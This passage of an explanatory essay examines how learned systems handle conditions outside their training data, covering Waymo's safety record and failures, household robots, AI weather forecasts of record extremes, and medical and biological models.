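The human drivers in the comparison include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many of them drove old cars. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo says that nobody has mileage data for such drivers, but it cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The newness of Waymo's cars therefore explains little of the difference, but it is unknown how much sobriety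 and attention explain.

Waymo also chose the method and did the analysis, although it publishes the data. TechSpot describes an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In that check, Waymo had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. That measure includes many minor crashes, so it is consistent with the larger reduction in serious ones.

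Quartz (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. There isn't yet enough data to tell whether the cars prevent deaths. Vance used a figure of one fatal accident per 100 million miles for American drivers. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

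More fundamentally, crash rates leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as blocking an ambulance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, complained about such failures in July 2026. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* lists cases in which driverless cars from unnamed companies drove into active emergency scenes, got in the way of firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. In its letter to developers, NHTSA rejected the usual excuse that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

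### Rare events in a large fleet

Waymo equates 220 million miles with just over 250 human lifetimes of driving, so a lifetime is a little under 900,000 miles. If an odd event happens to a car once every million miles on average, a typical driver would meet it about once in a lifetime, and roughly four drivers in ten would never meet it. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, so the fleet would meet it four times a week, or about 200 times a year. If the cars got one in ten wrong, they would fail about 20 times a year. The fleet would meet even an event a hundred times rarer about twice a year.

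Incidents can appear in the news more often without the cars getting worse. Waymo's fleet drove about 2 million miles a week in October 2025 and twice that by February 2026, so the weekly number of incidents would have doubled even if the rate per mile had stayed the same. When NHTSA opened an investigation in 2025 after a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus, it also used the fleet's mileage to infer that similar incidents had probably happened before.

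A large fleet also has an advantage in learning from rare events. In 271 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met a once-in-a-million-miles event about 270 times. Engineers can study those cases and send a correction to every car, whereas a human driver who learns from a strange experience improves only their own driving.

But every car also has the same faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May 2026. A month earlier, five had driven past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on one day. Roadworks are common, so the software was mishandling familiar situations. In some cases it failed to recognise the roadworks, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped driving on freeways, changed the software, and started again in late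 June.

### Floods, school buses and fireworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The car therefore made a bad decision even though it had recognised the hazard.

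Waymo's first remedy changed the cars' maps and stopped them from operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads, while engineers worked on a permanent fix. It did not teach the cars to make better decisions, and it depended on knowing where and when a flood was coming. In Atlanta a few weeks later, the streets flooded before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood alert. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a passenger whose car got stuck three times on one trip. At the last stop, other cars were getting through in the left lane, where the water was lower, but hers took the right lane. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that the company suspended services in six cities as a result.

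In November, Waymo was still relying on suspensions. It tracked a Bay Area storm in advance and reduced its fleet, but one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down before the company halted service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Floods are rare for any one driver, but each one affects many cars at once, and more as the fleet grows.

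Stopped school buses are a clearer example of failure in a familiar situation, because they are on the roads every school day. Drivers in Texas must stop while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces one fault to an August 2025 software release that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. A car would stop for the bus, then drive on to make room because the software had determined that the car was in the bus's way. The rule about making room was already in the software before the release, but had not caused this problem. Waymo corrected the fault in November 2025 and recalled 3,067 vehicles.

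Cars kept passing school buses after the correction, at least once because of human error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, gives the question as "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

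Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* notes that Waymo refused a request from Austin's school district to stop operating during school bus hours. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, since most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had made further improvements and had received no citations since March.

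On 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars blocked roads and intersections as more than 100,000 people left a fireworks show on San Francisco's waterfront. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of the cars got stuck and that some ran out of power and needed towing. Small adds that some people waited behind them for more than three hours. In Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, the company blames unplanned road closures. Unlike the date and the crowd, these closures were not predictable. A failure that is a nuisance in one car can block the way out for other cars and everyone else when it affects dozens in the same few streets.

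Meanwhile, at least two cars elsewhere in the city drove over lit fireworks, and one, which was empty, caught fire. Nobody reported an injury. A burning firework in an intersection could well have been unfamiliar to the cars, but outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's training data or simulations included any. Most human drivers have never encountered one. With thousands of cars on the road on the one night of the year when people set off fireworks in the street, at least one car was likely to encounter one.

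### What maps, limits and remote help contribute

Waymo's cars combine learning with maps, which supply facts about the road that the cars would otherwise have to work out from their sensors. The company also limits where and when the cars drive. A limited service area keeps them away from kinds of cases that never occurred in training, which lowers u, the share of such cases, in the earlier bound on error under new conditions. Waymo can extend the area as its data grow.

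Developers can use simulation to turn a rare event that the fleet has met once into thousands of training cases, by varying the speeds, positions and weather. They can also use it to test the software on events too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulator contains only the kinds of event that somebody recorded or thought of, and simulated pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

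Remote assistants deal with some of the remaining cases. Karpathy suspected that they did more than people realised, and said that in some sense the industry had moved the driver out of sight instead of removing them. But Waymo's assistants can't be doing most of the driving. In February 2026, about 70 were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which together drove over 4 million miles a week. That is one assistant for every 43 cars, and about 340 miles of driving for each hour an assistant works.

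Remote assistants may still matter a great deal, because the cars ask for help in the situations that their training covers worst. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), Waymo says its assistants give advice and do not directly control the cars. However, the passenger in Atlanta said an agent had reversed her car out of the water. Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the industry of "a stunning lack of transparency" about remote assistance. The system is also vulnerable to events that affect a whole city. If 1,000 cars asked for help at once, each of the 70 assistants would have about 14 requests to answer.

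Waymo's safety record is therefore evidence about learned software combined with maps, operating limits and people. It refutes the claim that a system built largely on machine learning can't drive reliably in an open, changing city, but not Marcus's claim that performance depends on how well the data cover the road, since much of Waymo's engineering exists to improve that coverage or to keep the cars where it is good. Anguelov said in 2021 that Waymo combined machine learning with expert knowledge because learning alone was weak on rare cases. The company apparently still thinks so. AInauten's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* summarises an interview in which Waymo, after 200 million driverless miles, denied that more data and smarter models offer a shortcut.

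Waymo's expansion to new cities gives some idea of how well the learned part of its system carries over. Atlanta has its own road layouts and traffic patterns, yet Waymo's cars had about 7 injury crashes in their first 8.6 million miles there, while human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance. Waymo had mapped the city beforehand, but a system that had only memorised the streets of Phoenix and San Francisco would have done much worse.

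### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a household robot has to pick them up, open them and put them away. Robots also have much less data to learn from. Companies can record billions of miles of human driving, but there are no comparable recordings of robot arms folding towels, so researchers usually have to collect demonstrations by guiding a robot or a hand-held gripper through each task. Their choice of demonstrations therefore matters a great deal.

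For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks, such as pouring water, and varied the number of places, objects and demonstrations separately. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of training places and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two further tasks in new places with new objects. Tong and colleagues' experiments with routes had a similar result.

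Each of those robots could do only one task. The company Physical Intelligence built a model for a wider range of tasks. *π0.5* (2025) describes how it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not trained in. The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, but the great majority of examples came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and images and text from the web. The model performed better in new homes as the number of training homes increased, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes.

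The model also did considerably worse in new homes when trained without the data from other robots, and had more trouble with unfamiliar kinds of object when trained without the web data. Captioned photographs can teach a robot what a colander looks like even if it has never picked one up. These results are good evidence that broad training helps with a physical task, but homes resemble one another, and the model still made frequent mistakes.

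Factory operators can take the opposite approach and keep the setting as constant as possible. Even so, a robot that picked and packed car parts with 96% success would fail with about 40 of every 1,000 parts. That may be tolerable if a worker is nearby to fix mistakes, but an unattended line needs far fewer failures.

Developers can also use a general-purpose language model to control a robot, and can test it cheaply in a simulator. If a model built mainly for text and code did well there, that would suggest some of its ability carries over to controlling a body, although its training data may have included material about robots. But a simulator lacks the worn joints, slippery objects and poor lighting of real settings, so the same model might do much worse with a real robot.

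## Weather, medicine and biology under new conditions

Weather models have one task and decades of dense data, but the weather keeps breaking records. Anyone can check whether a temperature is a record without looking at a model's score. Coverage is harder to test in other fields, where the model's score is itself used to judge whether the training data covered a case.

### Record heat, cold and wind

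Traditional physics-based models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve equations for how it changes. AI models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. They use the state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, then repeat the step to forecast further ahead. On average they do very well. GraphCast beat HRES, the leading physics-based model, on 90% of 1,380 measures, as Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, a review of 73 studies.

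Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether this lead extends to record-breaking weather. They divided the land outside Antarctica into small cells and counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than every value for the same cell and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can account for many of them.

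Across all cases, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range, and its lead was largest in short forecasts. The AI forecasts were too cool for record heat, too warm for record cold and too weak for record wind, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in their training data.

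### Why squared error mutes extremes

Developers often train such models to minimise squared error. For a forecast a of an uncertain outcome Y, the expected squared error is

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²,

which is smallest when a is the mean of Y. Suppose that in five days a city will reach either 42 °C or, if a cold front arrives in time, 34 °C, with equal probability. The best forecast by this measure is 38 °C, although that temperature will not occur. If the local record is 40 °C, the model won't predict a record even though the chance of one is 50%. A physics-based run follows one possible future, so it would give 42 °C or 34 °C.

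*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), both replies from October 2026, argue that Zhang and colleagues mistook this effect for a failure to extrapolate. *Beyond the record* also points out that errors will grow with the margin by which a record is broken, even if a forecast predicts the mean perfectly and has no cap. Suppose the possible temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The temperature then beats the 40 °C record 16% of the time, and on those days the forecast of 38 °C is about 3 degrees too low on average. On days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, it is nearly 5 degrees too low on average.

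This explains the pattern in the AI errors, but not why HRES did better on the same records. A single run drawn at random from that bell curve would also average 38 °C on record days, and its scatter would raise its typical error from 3.2 to 3.8 degrees. HRES must have had some other advantage. It may predict extremes too readily, the data used to check the forecasts may favour it, or it may really be better at predicting extremes.

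### How the score and the reference data change the ranking

Zhang is also an author of Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, which compares HRES with three AI models on records from 2022. These are the results for forecasts one to ten days ahead:

| Model | Heat records missed | False heat alarms | Wind records missed | False wind alarms |
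|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

(False alarms are a share of all the records that a model predicted.)

HRES missed the fewest records, but it predicted about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred. It was generally best on a score that counts only the days when a record was broken, which leaves out those false alarms. On another score, which includes false alarms, Aurora was generally best and HRES did worse than all the AI models at longer ranges. This second score has its own bias, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply may prefer HRES, while one that would have to close its factories may prefer Aurora.

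The models differed mostly in how readily they predict records. They were similarly good at distinguishing records from other cases, though Pangu-Weather was consistently worst. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) used the same statistical method to turn every model's forecasts into probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. However, the method was fitted to the test data, so the results show the best a user could get from each model.

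The choice of reference data also matters, because no dataset records the true temperature everywhere. Besides ERA5, researchers use the analysis from which HRES starts its forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 in both.

Zhang and colleagues' main comparison checked the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. HRES was also more accurate when they checked versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the HRES analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues later rescored two-day forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. For record temperatures, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when the reference was its own analysis. For record wind, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. The evidence for a real weakness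 in these AI models is therefore much stronger for wind than for temperature.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble, a set of several dozen possible forecasts. If half of them reach a record 42 °C and half reach 34 °C, the estimated chance of a record is 50%. Physics-based forecasting centres have long produced ensembles too, so the two kinds can be compared fairly.

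Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the leading physics-based ensemble on heat, cold and wind records set in 2022. Their score covers both the probability and the size of a record, and counts false alarms. When scored against the ERA5 reanalysis, the AI ensembles had 18–34% lower error for heat and 34–41% lower error for cold two days ahead. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four also did 16–19% better on wind at two days, but the fourth, a small version of Google's GenCast, did 29% worse.

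The advantage for heat grew to 55–62% for records broken by a wide margin. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 28 such cases occurred and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted these events about eight times too often. On the 28 cases, Google's WeatherNext 2 did worse than the physics-based ensemble by another measure. For wind records broken by a wide margin, two of the AI ensembles were about 5% behind the physics-based ensemble at ten days.

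Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and a full operational version of GenCast on heat alone. Measured against the HRES analysis, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so much of the gap came from known biases that forecasters can remove. The AI models still gave better probabilities than the corrected ensemble.

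The AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble was inconsistent when checked against ERA5. The best independent check comes from 5,778 weather stations. For 62–63% of the heat records at these stations, no member of the physics-based ensemble forecast a temperature as high as the record. The figure for the AI ensembles was 50–52%, so they were better at forecasting record heat but still missed about half of the records.

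*Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke had suspected AI ensembles would have similar trouble extrapolating. The results for heat count against that expectation. In November, Messori and colleagues still concluded that physics-based models generally predict record-breaking weather better. But their review left out preprints, including both replies, and nearly all the evaluations of records it covered used models that give a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

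### Records that are new only in one place

Weather that sets a record in one city may be ordinary somewhere else. A global model trains on weather from everywhere, so a local record may still fall within its training data.

In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, where the previous maximum in ERA5 was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, found that GraphCast had predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead. FuXi predicted the timing correctly, but its peak was below the previous maximum. Many storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the researchers think GraphCast learned from those. They call this translocation, to distinguish it from extrapolation from weaker local storms. They did not test this explanation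 directly by retraining GraphCast without the storms from other regions.

The same group did run that test on hurricanes with a smaller model, FourCastNet, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They removed every training sample that contained a tropical storm of about Category 3 or above, then tested the model on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest kind. The storms it predicted barely grew beyond the strongest in its training data. When a forecast started from a storm that was already stronger than that, the model predicted that it would weaken. Removing the same number of samples at random did not cause these failures.

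A model whose training data lacked strong storms only from the western Pacific did much better in that region. It forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as a model with full training did. Storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure were still in the training data but did not help; wind and pressure are related differently in those storms.

This is some of the clearest evidence for the coverage version of the sceptical claim, because the researchers controlled what was missing. It also shows that average scores can hide such a gap, since all the versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well. The October replies defined records locally, so the AI ensembles may have succeeded through translocation, and their success doesn't show that they could forecast weather that had never occurred anywhere on Earth.

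Hurricane winds are still a problem for the newer models. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms from 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble. But it underestimated peak winds, and the ensemble came closer. The rarity of such winds may not be the only cause, because ERA5 also understates hurricane winds, so a model that reproduced its training data perfectly would too.

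### Cancer slides, cardiac arrest and CT scans

In medicine, new conditions usually mean another hospital or country, with different patients, equipment and routines. A test on held-back cases from the original hospital can't measure how much those differences affect a model's performance.

A 2026 study in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* found that models for reading cancer images rely on shortcuts. To illustrate, suppose a model has to tell from a slide of tumour tissue whether the tumour has mutation A, and half of the tumours do. Mutation B visibly changes the tissue and occurs in 80% of tumours with A and 20% of those without. A model that detects only B will be right about A 80% of the time. If the two mutations are unrelated among another hospital's patients, its accuracy there falls to 50%. More slides from the first hospital would not expose the mistake, but testing the model only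 on tumours with B would, because it would predict A for all of them.

Shortcuts may partly explain why the models in Miller and colleagues' experiments varied so much in accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital. Differences in how laboratories stain and scan their slides could also cause such variation.

Adaptation can repair some failures. A cardiac-arrest model lost accuracy on patients in Vietnam, then recovered after researchers adapted it. Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning it on cases from the new setting, which supplies the labels that the learners in the impossibility theorems lacked. The recovery suggests that the model's earlier training was still useful, though a model trained only on Vietnamese patients might have done as well. To detect a loss of accuracy so that it can be corrected, a hospital also needs records of its own patients' outcomes.

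RADAR, a model for abdominal CT scans published in *Science* in 2026, is the strongest success of the three. Its developers trained it on 424,911 examinations, and its performance held up in eight outside centres. In a training set of that size, a condition that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear about 42 times, while one that affects one in a million would probably not appear at all. CT has an advantage over tissue slides because scanners record density on a common scale, where water is 0 and air is −1,000.

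Eight centres are far better evidence than one, but they are a small sample of hospitals. Even if they had been chosen at random and the model had worked in all of them, it could still fail in up to 31% of hospitals (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Centres that take part in research probably resemble one another more than hospitals in general do.

### Biology's "transferability crisis"

A 2026 article in *PLOS Biology* argues that biology faces a "transferability crisis", in which a model can do well on the data its makers used and then fail when others apply it elsewhere.

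There are good reasons to expect this in biology. The equations that govern the air are the same in Dubai and Florida, but the same gene can have different effects in a liver cell and a nerve cell, or in a mouse and a person. A change of cell type can therefore bring concept shift as well as covariate shift, and then more data from the first cell type may not help. A laboratory's reagents, instruments and order of processing samples also affect the data. If one laboratory supplies most of the diseased samples and another most of the healthy ones, a model can learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the disease.

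Ordinary tests can miss these problems because living things are related. If a researcher splits a collection of proteins at random, many of the test proteins will have close relatives in the training set. Withholding whole families of proteins, or all the data from one laboratory, is a harder test. But it is not always decisive, because a withheld group may still resemble the rest of the data, as Li, Rubungo and colleagues found with materials.

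### What the models that transferred had in common

The amount of training data does not distinguish the successes from the failures. The FourCastNet version trained without strong hurricanes had as many samples as the version trained with random samples removed, but only the version without strong hurricanes failed. RADAR's 424,911 examinations would have helped much less if they had all looked alike, just as extra photographs from the same source did little to improve robustness in the image-recognition retests.

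It mattered more whether the training data contained cases that worked in the same way as the new ones. The Dubai storm had counterparts elsewhere, and so did Pacific hurricanes when the Atlantic ones remained in the data. By contrast, when a model relies on a shortcut in cancer images, new slides may look familiar even though the link between the visible sign and the mutation has changed. Surface resemblance is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will transfer. Low-pressure storms outside the tropics resembled hurricanes in one respect, but having them in the training data did not help.

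When suitable cases don't exist, developers can supply some of the missing knowledge from equations. Messori and colleagues found that combining machine learning with a physics-based model gave some of the largest and most consistent gains in forecasting extreme weather. In one example, researchers used Pangu-Weather instead of a physics-based global model to set the conditions at the borders of a regional physics-based model. This extended useful forecasts of the most extreme rain in northern China's July 2023 floods from three days ahead to 8.5. Pangu-Weather provided the large-scale weather pattern, which it predicts well, and the regional model's equations provided the intensity. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated extremes to the training data. Both methods depend on equations that hold beyond the historical record, and nobody has such equations for most questions in medicine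 and biology.

The fields also differ in how soon people can detect a model's failures. A weather service can check every forecast against the actual weather within days, across the whole world. A hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and may never learn about a tumour that both the model and the doctor missed. In biology, checking a prediction can require a new experiment.
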